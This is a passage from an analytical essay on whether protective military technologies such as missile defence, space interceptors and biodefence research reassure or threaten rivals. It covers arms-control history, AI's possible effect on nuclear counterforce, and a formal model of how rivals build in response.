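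In June President Hoover proposed abolishing all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns, but the conference did not adopt the ban. Hitler took power the following January, Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks petered out in 1934 without a treaty.

Critics sometimes overstate how strongly the Geneva disarmament conference shows that states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A delegate who calls his own country's submarines defensive may know that they can also be used to attack. France also wanted guarantees against Germany before it would disarm, and Germany wanted equality with France, so even a flawless list of offensive weapons might not have produced a treaty. Jervis concluded that such treaties are rare either because offensive weapons are hard to identify or because states are unwilling to make their rivals secure, and the conference does not show which explanation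 is right.

The one point the experts clearly agreed on would not have helped much either. Most of the tanks Germany sent into France in 1940 were light or medium, and France had heavier ones. The German tanks were dangerous because the army massed them in armoured divisions, linked them by radio and trained their crews to drive deep behind the front with air support.

### Judging the whole posture

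The best reply to Madariaga is that an observer who cannot tell whether a tank is meant for attack or defence may still be able to tell whether an army is, by looking at how a state combines its weapons, where it keeps them and what its soldiers practise. An army preparing to invade needs fuel and ammunition near the border, bridges it can lay across rivers, and units that rehearse long advances. A militia that takes weeks to assemble and whose guns are fixed in concrete is poorly equipped to invade. Jervis thought that a country which relied on fortresses and immovable artillery, with only enough troops to staff them, would pose little threat to its neighbours.

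But a state's military posture is evidence only of what it could do soon. The state can later buy the trucks and bridges it would need to attack, and a future government may want to. A rival that sees a defensive army can reasonably conclude that it has months or years of warning. That warning is valuable because it lets the rival put off its own build-up, though it may still need one eventually.

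The reply also works best for armies, which have thousands of visible parts. It helps less when a single device or laboratory can serve both attack and defense, as with AI that finds and repairs software flaws. Two older cases show how hard it can be to tell whether such a capability is only protective.

### Interceptors that can hit satellites

A space-based interceptor is a small guided rocket that waits in orbit and destroys a ballistic missile by colliding with it. The United States is developing such interceptors for its planned Golden Dome missile defence. The US Space Force announced in April that 12 companies had agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototypes, according to Common Dreams (2026), a campaigning American news outlet.

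An interceptor that can hit an intercontinental missile while its engines are burning can probably also destroy satellites, which are much easier targets. The missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, and in that time the interceptor's operators have to detect the launch, choose a path and get the interceptor across hundreds of kilometres. An enemy can calculate a satellite's path days ahead, and most satellites have no protection. The US Navy showed how easily a missile interceptor can become an anti-satellite weapon in 2008, when it shot down a failing American spy satellite with an SM-3, a ship-launched interceptor designed for ballistic missiles, after engineers had modified the software.

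Designers could not easily remove an orbiting interceptor's ability to attack satellites. To reach a missile in time, the interceptor may need to change its speed by around 4 kilometres per second. Climbing from a low orbit to the communications and early-warning satellites, some 36,000 kilometres up, takes a change of only about 2.4 kilometres per second. The climb lasts roughly five hours, so an interceptor whose battery and guidance worked for only a few minutes could not reach them. But a rival would have to inspect the interceptor closely to confirm that limit, and the limit would not protect satellites in low orbits, which pass near the interceptors anyway.

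Limits on testing would help a little. Other countries can see whether a state has practised against objects in orbit, but a state can learn most of the same skills from a successful test against a missile. For years, China and Russia have promoted a treaty to ban weapons in orbit. Common Dreams reports that Washington has rejected it because it would not deal adequately with ground-based anti-satellite weapons and nobody could verify it effectively.

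The same report shows how differently two governments describe similar weapons. After Reuters reported that China had tested a weapon able to attack satellites from orbit, a Pentagon spokesperson called this a threat to American security. In September, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink had acknowledged that the United States already has weapons in orbit, describing them as "capable of defending the Joint Force against hostile adversary action". Both governments may be sincere, but a Chinese planner deciding whether to protect or duplicate China's satellites still has to prepare for what the American weapons can do. The first premise therefore fails for interceptors in orbit.

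### Biodefence research

The finished products of biodefence, such as vaccines and masks, are among the clearest cases of protection, but the research behind them is less clearly protective because a weapons programme would take many of the same steps. Scientists who want to test a vaccine against an airborne attack need the pathogen and have to expose animals to it as an aerosol. To prepare for a strain that an enemy might engineer, they may have to engineer it first.

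The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention does not resolve this, because it defines violations largely by purpose. States may keep pathogens if they can justify the types and quantities for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a draft system of declarations and visits in 2001. That September, the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and military intelligence planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described. The government said that all three were defensive, which may well be true, but a foreign analyst with the same list of activities and no access to the people involved would have had trouble confirming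 it.

The scale of a biological programme gives a rival some evidence of its purpose. A programme preparing for war usually needs large fermenters, equipment for filling munitions and troops who train with them, while a vaccine laboratory can work with tiny amounts of a pathogen. Scale is least informative for contagious diseases, since a small quantity might be enough to start an epidemic.

The Soviet Union may have misjudged American biodefence. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 but kept a defensive programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet weapons effort, later recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the renunciation was a trick. He wrote that a tour of American sites in December 1991 convinced him otherwise. If his memory is accurate, he was persuaded by a visit after two decades of American statements had failed to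 persuade him. But the Soviet Union was by then running a huge offensive programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave its officials good reason to believe, or to say they believed, that the Americans were doing the same.

Russia's recent accusations are even harder to read as honest fear. Since 2022 Russia has claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons, but United Nations officials have said that they know of no such programme. The claims also helped to justify an invasion. Still, they show that ambiguity does harm even when nobody is really confused, because a government that wants a pretext can point to laboratories that do hold pathogens.

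### Non-offensive defence

In the 1980s a group of researchers and former officers, many of them West German or Danish, argued that if rivals could not tell whether an army was meant for defence or attack, governments should redesign it. They called this idea non-offensive or non-provocative defence. It took the same basic approach as offence-defence theory, although Glaser writes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the theory apparently did not directly influence it.

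The West German researcher Horst Afheldt proposed covering the country with a network of small infantry teams. Each team would know its own patch of ground and fight from prepared positions with anti-tank weapons, supported by rockets from further back. The force would have no armoured divisions that could cross into East Germany and no large bases worth destroying in a surprise attack. Lutz Unterseher's group proposed a design that people compared to a spider in its web. It kept some tanks but made them depend on the local network for supplies and information, so that they would fight well only at home.

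An outsider could have verified much of this. Tank divisions, bridging units and long-range bombers are hard to hide, and a country without them cannot quickly improvise an invasion. The plans' demands on West Germany were much harder to accept. Its army would have had to fight the whole war on German soil, with little means of retaking a lost city. Its allies would have had to reorganise too, or the Soviet Union would still have faced American and British armoured divisions stationed next to the infantry teams.

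No NATO government adopted such a design as a whole, though the West German Social Democrats, who were in opposition, took up the related goal of a "structural inability to attack". The most important convert was Mikhail Gorbachev, who told the United Nations in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a treaty. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault troops and river-crossing units. Withdrawing the crossing units was a more informative signal than the size of the troop cut. Soviet defenders had little need of assault-crossing equipment in East Germany, but an army heading for the Rhine could not do without it, so a greedy state would have been reluctant to give it up.

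### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

NATO and the Warsaw Pact put a similar idea into law in November 1990. Their treaty aimed to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, each alliance could keep:

- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
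- 2,000 attack helicopters

No single country could hold more than roughly a third of the two alliances' combined total in most categories. The treaty also limited each alliance to 740 bridge-laying vehicles in active units.

The negotiators avoided the 1932 dispute over which weapons were offensive by using definitions that an inspector could check by weighing and measuring. They defined a tank as an armoured vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn full circle. Because the treaty left both sides with equal numbers, the negotiators only had to agree that neither side should have many more tanks than the other, and not on whether tanks were offensive.

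Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, governments exchanged detailed figures every year, accepted inspections at short notice and let foreign officers watch the destruction of their tanks. The treaty's limits did not cover equipment east of the Urals, and the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons there before signing. It also assigned several army divisions to coastal defence under the navy and argued that their equipment did not count. The other members objected, and the Soviet Union gave way in 1991. The inspections exposed the discrepancy, and the governments that noticed it had a forum where they could object.

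By the end of 1995 the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in 1991 and the Soviet Union had collapsed, so Russia and its neighbours would have scrapped many of these weapons anyway for lack of money. But the treaty let each member see that the others were also reducing their weapons.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe lasted as long as Russia thought the limits suited its interests. In the 1990s Russia complained about restrictions on its forces near Chechnya and won a revision. In 1999 the members signed an updated treaty that replaced alliance ceilings with national ones, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended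 theirs.

The ceilings were also too high to constrain Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The treaty had allowed Russia about 6,400 tanks west of the Urals, which looked modest beside NATO's combined armies, but Russia had only around 3,000 tanks in active service on the eve of the invasion.

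## When protection makes it safer to attack

Missile defence is the hardest case for the premise that protection does not make attack safer. A shield that could not stop a full nuclear attack may still be useful against the few weapons a rival has left after a surprise attack on its forces. The rival may therefore fear that the shield's owner will attack first, even if it knows that the interceptors can hit only incoming warheads.

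### A weak shield after a first strike

The United States defends its territory against intercontinental missiles with 44 interceptors in underground silos, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into a warhead in space. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still lists 44, and says Washington kept the number low because it was planning for countries such as North Korea, not Russia or China. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and that operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead.

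This example illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate what would happen in a war. It assumes that each shot hits or misses independently and that the enemy uses no decoys. If each interceptor has a 45 per cent chance of missing, the chance that four fired at one warhead all miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent, so they have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. Forty-four interceptors can engage 11 warheads, with four fired at each, and stop about 10.5 of them on average.

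If a rival has 400 warheads that can reach the United States and fires them all, the shield stops 10.5 of them, or under 3 per cent, and about 390 get through. If the United States strikes first and destroys 380, the rival has only 20 left to fire. The shield still stops 10.5, which is about half of the smaller attack.

| Warheads the rival can still fire | Stopped, with no decoys | Get through, with no decoys | Stopped, with nine perfect decoys per warhead |
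|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10.5 (2.6%) | 389.5 | 1.1 (0.3%) |
| 100 | 10.5 (10.5%) | 89.5 | 1.1 (1%) |
| 20 | 10.5 (53%) | 9.5 | 1.1 (5%) |
| 11 | 10.5 (96%) | 0.5 | 1.1 (10%) |

The shield stops the same number of warheads in every row, so its value depends on how much difference ten explosions make. A country hit by 390 warheads would no longer function, and ten more would hardly matter. If only 20 were coming, stopping ten might save ten cities. If the first strike leaves 11 warheads, there is a 63 per cent chance that none gets through. The shield therefore becomes more valuable as the first strike becomes more thorough, and improving the shield lets the attacker destroy fewer warheads in that strike. This is why Lieber and Press (2017) count missile defence among the non-nuclear means of attacking a nuclear arsenal.

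Strategists disagree about whether the difference between 20 explosions and ten should affect decisions. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the two camps in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that a state which cannot destroy practically all of its rival's weapons gains nothing useful from destroying 90 per cent, since the rest would devastate it anyway. The "damage limitation" school sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Its view has long been US government policy, so a rival's planners have good reason to calculate such differences even if most academics think they don't matter.

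### How far the figures can be trusted

The *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021), from the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, gives a slightly higher success rate of 63 per cent, or 12 intercepts in 19 attempts up to August 2021. At that rate, four shots at each warhead would stop 98 per cent of those engaged, which raises the total stopped in the example only from 10.5 to 10.8.

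The assumption that shots are independent matters more. In three of the failed tests the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, and in two the interceptor never left its silo. If a design fault caused one shot to miss, it might cause the next three to miss too. In the extreme case, where all four succeed or fail together, the chance of stopping a warhead stays at 55 per cent and the 44 interceptors stop six warheads. Engineers have little evidence on how close reality is to that extreme, because they have tested a salvo only once, with two interceptors.

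Decoys matter most. In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a foil balloon travels on the same path as a warhead. If each of the 20 surviving warheads flies with nine balloons that the defence cannot tell apart from it, the interceptors face 200 objects. They can still engage only 11, which on average include 1.1 real warheads. Lamb (2026), a physicist who chaired the Physical Society's study, thinks in *Golden Dome* that dozens of decoys might accompany each warhead. A rival could also explode one warhead high above the atmosphere to blind the radars, which would be worth using one of its 20 weapons.

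Past tests give little reason to think the interceptors would work in a real attack. The testers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor with this difference in advance. They also timed every successful test so that the sun lit the target. The American Institute of Physics reports that a Missile Defense Agency spokesperson answered such criticism by pointing to recent successes in "operationally realistic scenarios".

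So on the most realistic assumptions the shield barely helps even after a first strike. It can still frighten a rival, because cautious governments on the two sides will make opposite assumptions. A president considering a first strike has to worry that the rival's decoys will work, while the rival's planners have to worry that the decoys will fail, or that American engineers have secretly learned to tell them from real warheads. The Physical Society similarly observes that defence against nuclear missiles protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but its harmful effects on rivals begin immediately.

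The rival also has to allow for interceptors bought for another purpose. In November 2020 a US Navy destroyer used an SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor for shorter-range missiles, to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental one. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the test made the interceptor a potential second system for defending American territory. The navy's ships could carry scores or hundreds of them. If 200 joined the existing 44 and performed as well, which is a generous assumption, the number of warheads stopped would rise from 10.5 to about 58. The Physical Society doubts that the interceptor suits this job, but expects the combined stock to far exceed the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike.

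### Why an attacker gets more from the same shield

A country that strikes first can use its shield under much better conditions than one that waits. The best American radar for telling warheads from decoys sits on a floating platform, which has to move into position beforehand. In the 2020 test, the destroyer also had to change position to reach its target. An attacker chooses the day, so it can have the platform and ships in place, while a defender caught by surprise may have the platform in port and the ships elsewhere.

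The attacker also needs less time to decide whether to intercept a launch. Lamb allows a system that intercepts missiles during launch 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to work out the missile's path and 30 more to identify the type of missile and whether the launch is only a test. That leaves 45 to 75 seconds for the interceptor to reach the missile. A government that has just destroyed most of its rival's missiles has little need to check whether the next launch is a test. The retaliation would probably also be easier to intercept, because crews who had lost contact with their commanders might fire one by one instead of together.

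These advantages apply to shields over cities; interceptors that protect only silos leave the attacker's population exposed.

### What a disarming strike would need

The table started from a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the rival's warheads, and nobody has shown that any state could do that to Russia or China. Missile silos are the easiest targets because they do not move, although only a near-direct hit destroys one. The attacker would also have to:

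- find every missile submarine at sea;
- find the mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry nuclear missiles along roads;
- hit all these targets within minutes, before the rival could launch;
- cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces;
- intercept whatever survived.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, not physics, has kept these tasks out of reach. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, but only for the country with the best AI. That country could then launch many radar satellites to look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, send underwater drones to follow the submarines, and deploy tens of thousands of interceptors.

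In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale thinks a strike would be most feasible in peacetime, when most launchers would be in their garrisons and most submarines in port, leaving only a handful of submarines to find. Missiles fired from near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while he thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order retaliation. He estimates that it would take two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a usable first strike. These are all one author's estimates. Peacetime is also when a government would have the least reason to strike. In a crisis, a frightened leader might be tempted, but the mobile launchers would already be on the roads and more submarines would be at sea.

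### Could AI make it cheap enough?

Pimpale shows only that a tenfold cost saving from AI is conceivable. His evidence on cost comes mainly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration. AI could do much of this work, but even if it did all of it for free, the 31 to 51 per cent that the companies spend on production would remain. Their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, production would also have to become between two-thirds and four-fifths cheaper. Pimpale supports this possibility with the example of a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can sell for over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, with design and testing making up most of the rest.

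Even a tenfold saving might not be enough. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make it as expensive as the $1 million missile it has to stop. The gap is far larger for interceptors in orbit. Lamb estimates that using them to counter one more intercontinental missile costs about 1,000 times as much as the missile.

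Pimpale envisions about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Most would be on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment, and Lamb estimates that it takes about 6,000 to keep one within reach of a single solid-fuel missile launched from anywhere. On that basis, 100,000 could engage about 16 missiles fired together from one area if every interceptor worked, and only five if each missile needed three shots. Russia's full force would overwhelm such a system, but the system might cope with what was left of that force after a first strike. The same reasoning applies to the 44 interceptors on a much smaller scale.

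Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, expect Russia and China to get round orbiting interceptors easily. Russia and China could, for example, build missiles that burn faster. A submarine-launched missile can already be on course for an American city after burning for 100 seconds, which by Lamb's timetable leaves an interceptor 25 seconds to reach it. AI might shorten the time needed for computing and identification, but the interceptor would still need time to reach the missile.

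### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case for secure retaliation

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible. In the same interview, and in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that physics and cheap countermeasures will keep retaliation secure unless AI progress is extremely fast.

Their best example is the submarine. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers depend on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided without noticing each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the hunted navy could respond with jamming or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The attacker would also need to find every submarine at the same moment, without a rehearsal. If ten were at sea and it had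 a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of sinking them all. One survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. The 44 interceptors would stop about 5 per cent of those, so the shield couldn't make up for a missed submarine the way it can for a few missed trucks.

Other specialists mostly agree about submarines. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics as well as AI. Sanchez found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) concludes that hunting American submarines would be enormously expensive, with a very uncertain result. That conclusion is less reassuring for Moscow and Beijing, whose submarines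 the United States would have to find. In parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well because they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines now tend to stay close to home, where their navies can protect them.

Asia Times reports a bolder forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and Chinese claims of a system that would let only 5 per cent of enemy submarines survive. Two British analysts it cites point out that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the sounds of particular vessels.

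Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. American satellites and listening stations already collect more data than analysts can read, and China parades its launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train an AI on. AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bombard. But the owner can hide launchers in tunnels, hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive faster, and none of this requires advanced technology. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are more worried. They think a combination of new technologies could allow continuous tracking of both mobile launchers and submarines, which would weaken deterrence and set off an arms race.

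Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command. A bomb can't reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but an intruder in the network might delay an order to retaliate long enough for the attacker's missiles to arrive. But an attacker could not safely test this method, because a trial on the real network might look like the start of a war. Even a fully successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister on what to do if the country has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

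This part of their argument is probably the most outdated. Rodriguez recorded the interview in November 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos, an AI model that proved very good at finding software flaws. Pimpale cites Mythos as evidence that AI could confuse or delay a warning system, though he thinks an outright takeover is unlikely.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that AI could help missile defences track warheads better and tell them from decoys. But the AI would need reliable data on what enemy decoys look like, and a rival that knows the United States is watching its missile tests can hide its decoys or change them to mislead the AI. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo, which Russia is developing, or a bomb smuggled in by lorry.

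Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is stronger on present evidence, mainly because of submarines, but that evidence covers only foreseeable technology. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century, before the last of the US Navy's twelve new missile submarines had gone on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but if it came true, a state couldn't replace its submarine fleet in a few years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open dangerous periods in which one side improves before the other can adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that a large technological lead might make a first strike possible without making success certain enough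 to justify the risk.

A rival may not be able to tell whether such a period has begun. It can count the satellites and interceptors that go into orbit, but it can't see that American computers have become better at reading pictures the satellites were already taking. It may then suspect that a visible shield is the last part of a plan whose other parts are secret, even if those other parts don't exist.

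Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion also supports protective technology less than it first seems to. They expect retaliation to stay secure because states that feel threatened will build more warheads and decoys and scatter their launchers, which Winter-Levy calls "essentially a form of nuclear arms racing". A shield can therefore help start an arms race even if no state ever gets a first strike that works. Some responses are also dangerous in other ways, since a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to launch.

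### Do protected states take more risks?

No state has had a national shield that worked against nuclear missiles, so evidence on whether protection encourages risk has to come from smaller dangers. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, cancelling out the lives saved. Later researchers have mostly found a smaller effect. Governments might respond more strongly than drivers, because they can plan to use the extra safety.

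Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, is the most obvious case. Lamb estimates that it engages about half of the short-range rockets fired at Israel and hits 80 to 90 per cent of those. It is designed to leave rockets heading for open ground alone, so it stops a higher share of dangerous rockets than of all rockets. Israel invaded Gaza in January 2009, before it had Iron Dome. In November 2012, with Iron Dome protecting its cities, it bombed Gaza for eight days and agreed to a ceasefire without invading. In July 2014 it invaded again. Protection may have allowed the government to hold back in 2012, when heavy casualties at home would have increased the pressure to send in troops, and to keep fighting for longer in 2014. With only three wars to compare, we can't separate these effects from everything else that changed.

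The war with Iran in June 2025 comes closer to the nuclear example. Israel attacked first, hitting air defences, commanders and missile launchers, and then intercepted most of what Iran fired back. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in 12 days, which killed about 30 people in Israel. Israeli leaders very likely counted on their interceptors when they planned the war. But Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without a comparable shield, and by 2025 it had already weakened Iran's allies, so the shield may have made the decision easier without being the reason for it. Iran's missiles were also conventional. Lamb puts the Israeli and American interception rate against Iran's medium-range missiles at 60 to 80 per cent, and calculates that nine or ten small nuclear weapons could kill or injure half of Israel's population. A government that expected nuclear retaliation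 would be reckless to rely on a shield with that success rate.

Leaders' decisions depend more directly on what they believe about a shield than on how well it works. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush claimed that American Patriot interceptors had stopped nearly all the Iraqi missiles they engaged, and called this proof that missile defence works. Lamb finds no clear evidence that they stopped even one. The mistaken belief probably did some good, because Washington had sent Patriots to Israel partly to persuade its government to stay out of the war. In a nuclear crisis, the same mistake could lead a president to accept a risk he would otherwise refuse.

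Protection can also lead a government to take more risks without meaning to attack. Winter-Levy says the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on who has more weapons than on who is more willing to risk escalation. A state that expects to lose 10 cities instead of 20 may hold out longer over a blockade or a disputed island. Some supporters of a larger American shield want this kind of freedom. *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (Peters 2025) describes China and Russia as trying to constrain America's "freedom of action". A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the shield is meant to loosen that constraint.

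### Would a contented state exploit its shield?

The usual reply is that a state satisfied with the present order does not want to attack anyone, so making an attack safer does not tempt it. Some historical evidence supports this. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and did not use them to destroy its rival. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate such an attack, and partly to their wish to avoid another war.

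A rival has to plan for future governments too, and American assurances about missile defence have changed within a single generation of weapons. A 1999 law committed the United States to defending only against a "limited" missile attack. In its 2010 review, quoted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Defending America*, the Pentagon said that a large Russian or Chinese attack was "not the focus" of American missile defence. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited". In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Golden Dome programme, which Lamb describes as covering attacks by any adversary, including equals. The officials who gave the earlier assurances may have been sincere, but a Chinese planner who relied on them in 2010 would now be 15 years behind in building weapons.

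The reply also leaves out fear as a reason to attack. Suppose a contented government faces the same 400 warheads and cares only about how many explode on its own territory. Without a shield, it would absorb 20 if it struck first, while waiting would mean absorbing 400 if the rival attacked and none if it didn't. By this crude measure, striking first is better if the chance of a rival attack exceeds 5 per cent. The 44 interceptors would reduce the 20 to about 9.5 and the 400 to about 390, lowering the threshold to 2.4 per cent. Real leaders have many other reasons not to start a nuclear war, so the true thresholds would be far higher. But the shield lowers the threshold without changing anyone's ambitions, and the rival can make the same calculation. In a crisis, the rival may decide to launch at the first sign of an attack, which would give the contented government more reason to fear waiting.

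## How much a rival builds in answer to a defence

A government that is certain its neighbour will never strike first may still want to respond to the neighbour's missile shield. If it feels safe only while it can destroy 20 cities in retaliation, and the shield would save ten of them, it needs more missiles to feel as safe as before. This would contradict the third premise of the argument for protective technology, which is that the capability does not raise what rivals must build to stay secure. Whether the premise is true depends on what the rival wants its weapons for and how cheaply it can cancel out the defence.

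### A simple model of the response

This model is an illustration and does not describe any real arsenal. A rival builds x weapons at a cost of c each. The defence stops a share p of them, so y = (1 − p)x arrive. The rival places a value B(y) on being able to land y weapons, and each further arrival is worth less to it than the one before. It chooses x to make

B((1 − p)x) − cx

as large as possible. One more weapon costs c but adds only 1 − p to the number that arrive, and one more arrival is worth B′(y). The rival therefore stops building when

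(1 − p)B′(y) = c.

A better defence has two opposite effects on this condition. Each weapon is less likely to arrive, which makes it a worse buy. But fewer weapons arrive in total, so each arrival matters more. The balance between the two depends on

R = −yB″(y)/B′(y),

which measures how fast the value of one more arrival falls as arrivals increase. If the number arriving rises by 1 per cent, that value falls by about R per cent.

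Now let the defence improve so that 1 per cent fewer weapons get through. The next weapon loses 1 per cent of its value because it is less likely to arrive, and gains about R per cent because arrivals have become scarcer. If R is above 1, the weapon is now worth more than it costs and the rival builds more. If R is below 1, the rival builds fewer. Differentiating the condition gives the same answer:

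dx/dp = x(R − 1) / [R(1 − p)].

The table shows four rivals that would each build 100 weapons if there were no defence.

| Value of arriving weapons | R | Built if the defence stops half | Arrive | Built if it stops 90% | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = √y | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| B = ln y | 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| B = −1/y | 2 | 141 | 71 | 316 | 32 |
| A fixed number must land | Infinite | 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

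The defence in effect raises the price of each weapon that arrives from c to c/(1 − p). Similarly, when the price of petrol doubles, drivers who can easily take the bus cut back so much that they spend less on petrol than before, while those with no bus use a little less but spend more.

In every row but the last, fewer weapons arrive than before. The rival with B = −1/y builds 41 per cent more weapons and lands 29 per cent fewer, so a defence can provoke a build-up and still leave its owner better protected. That may be worthwhile for the owner, but it contradicts the third premise.

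### Which rivals build more

A state with a minimum deterrent, meaning just enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, has a high R. Almost all the value of its arsenal comes from the first 20 warheads that would reach their targets, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. If a defence threatens those 20, the state will spend heavily to restore them. An army that fires missiles at a neighbour's factories is more likely to have a low R, since each factory it hits is worth about as much as the last. If a defence stops half its missiles, the army may do better to spend the money on something else.

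The rival that adds the most weapons in response to a defence may be the one that wanted only to be left alone, while the one that hoped to gain by attacking may cut back. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that protection will calm frightened states.

Motive is an imperfect guide to R, however, because an aggressor's response also depends on how well the defence works. Suppose an aggressor must destroy a whole set of airfields before it can invade, and that this takes 100 arriving missiles. Each missile costs 1 and victory is worth 300. If the defence stops half the missiles, the aggressor builds 200, twice as many as it would need without a defence. If the defence stops 70 per cent, the aggressor would need 333, which would cost more than victory is worth, so it builds none.

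Missiles also take years to build, so a rival has to respond to the defence it expects. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, an article on the American defence website War on the Rocks, points out that a large budget and an ambitious goal can provoke a response even if the defence does not yet work. In the model, a rival that must land 100 weapons builds 200 if it expects the defence to stop half. If the defence turns out to stop only a tenth, 180 arrive, so the defender has paid for a defence and faces 80 more explosions than it would have without one.

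### When the interceptors run out

So far the defence has stopped the same share of any attack, however large. But a missile defence has a limited number of interceptors and can use each one only once. Suppose it has n of them, each engages one warhead and succeeds with probability p, and the rival has more than n warheads. The defence stops about pn warheads, and every warhead the rival adds beyond that means one more arrival. The rival's condition becomes

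B′(x − pn) = c.

The left side is no longer multiplied by 1 − p, so the rival builds pn extra warheads, whatever the value of R, and as many weapons arrive as if there were no defence. The only exception is if the extra cost makes the whole force not worth having, which is unlikely for a state that thinks its survival depends on that force.

The defender has paid for n interceptors and the rival for pn warheads. If an interceptor costs k and a warhead costs c, the defender has spent less than the rival only when k is less than pc. This is the same as saying that the marginal cost ratio, k/(pc), is below 1. The ratio is the cost of one more unit of defence divided by the cost of the extra attack that cancels it.

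If a warhead costs $20 million to build and deliver, and interceptors succeed 55 per cent of the time, as the American ground-based ones have in tests, an interceptor has to cost less than $11 million for stopping a warhead to cost less than adding one. Firing four at each warhead, as in the earlier example, stops 96 per cent of the warheads engaged, but that is only 0.24 warheads per interceptor, so the price has to be below $4.8 million. If each warhead also travels with nine decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from it, the defence has to fire at all ten objects, and the price has to be below $480,000.

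A defence of missile silos can force a rival to add far more warheads than the defender adds interceptors. Suppose an attacker wants to destroy all 100 of a country's silos and has one warhead for each. The defender secretly assigns one perfect interceptor to each of ten silos. Because the attacker doesn't know which ten, it has to send a second warhead to all 100, so it needs 100 more warheads to overcome ten interceptors. The defender has this advantage because only a few of its missiles need to survive. When the targets are cities, the rival has the advantage, because it needs to get only a few warheads through and can choose where to concentrate them.

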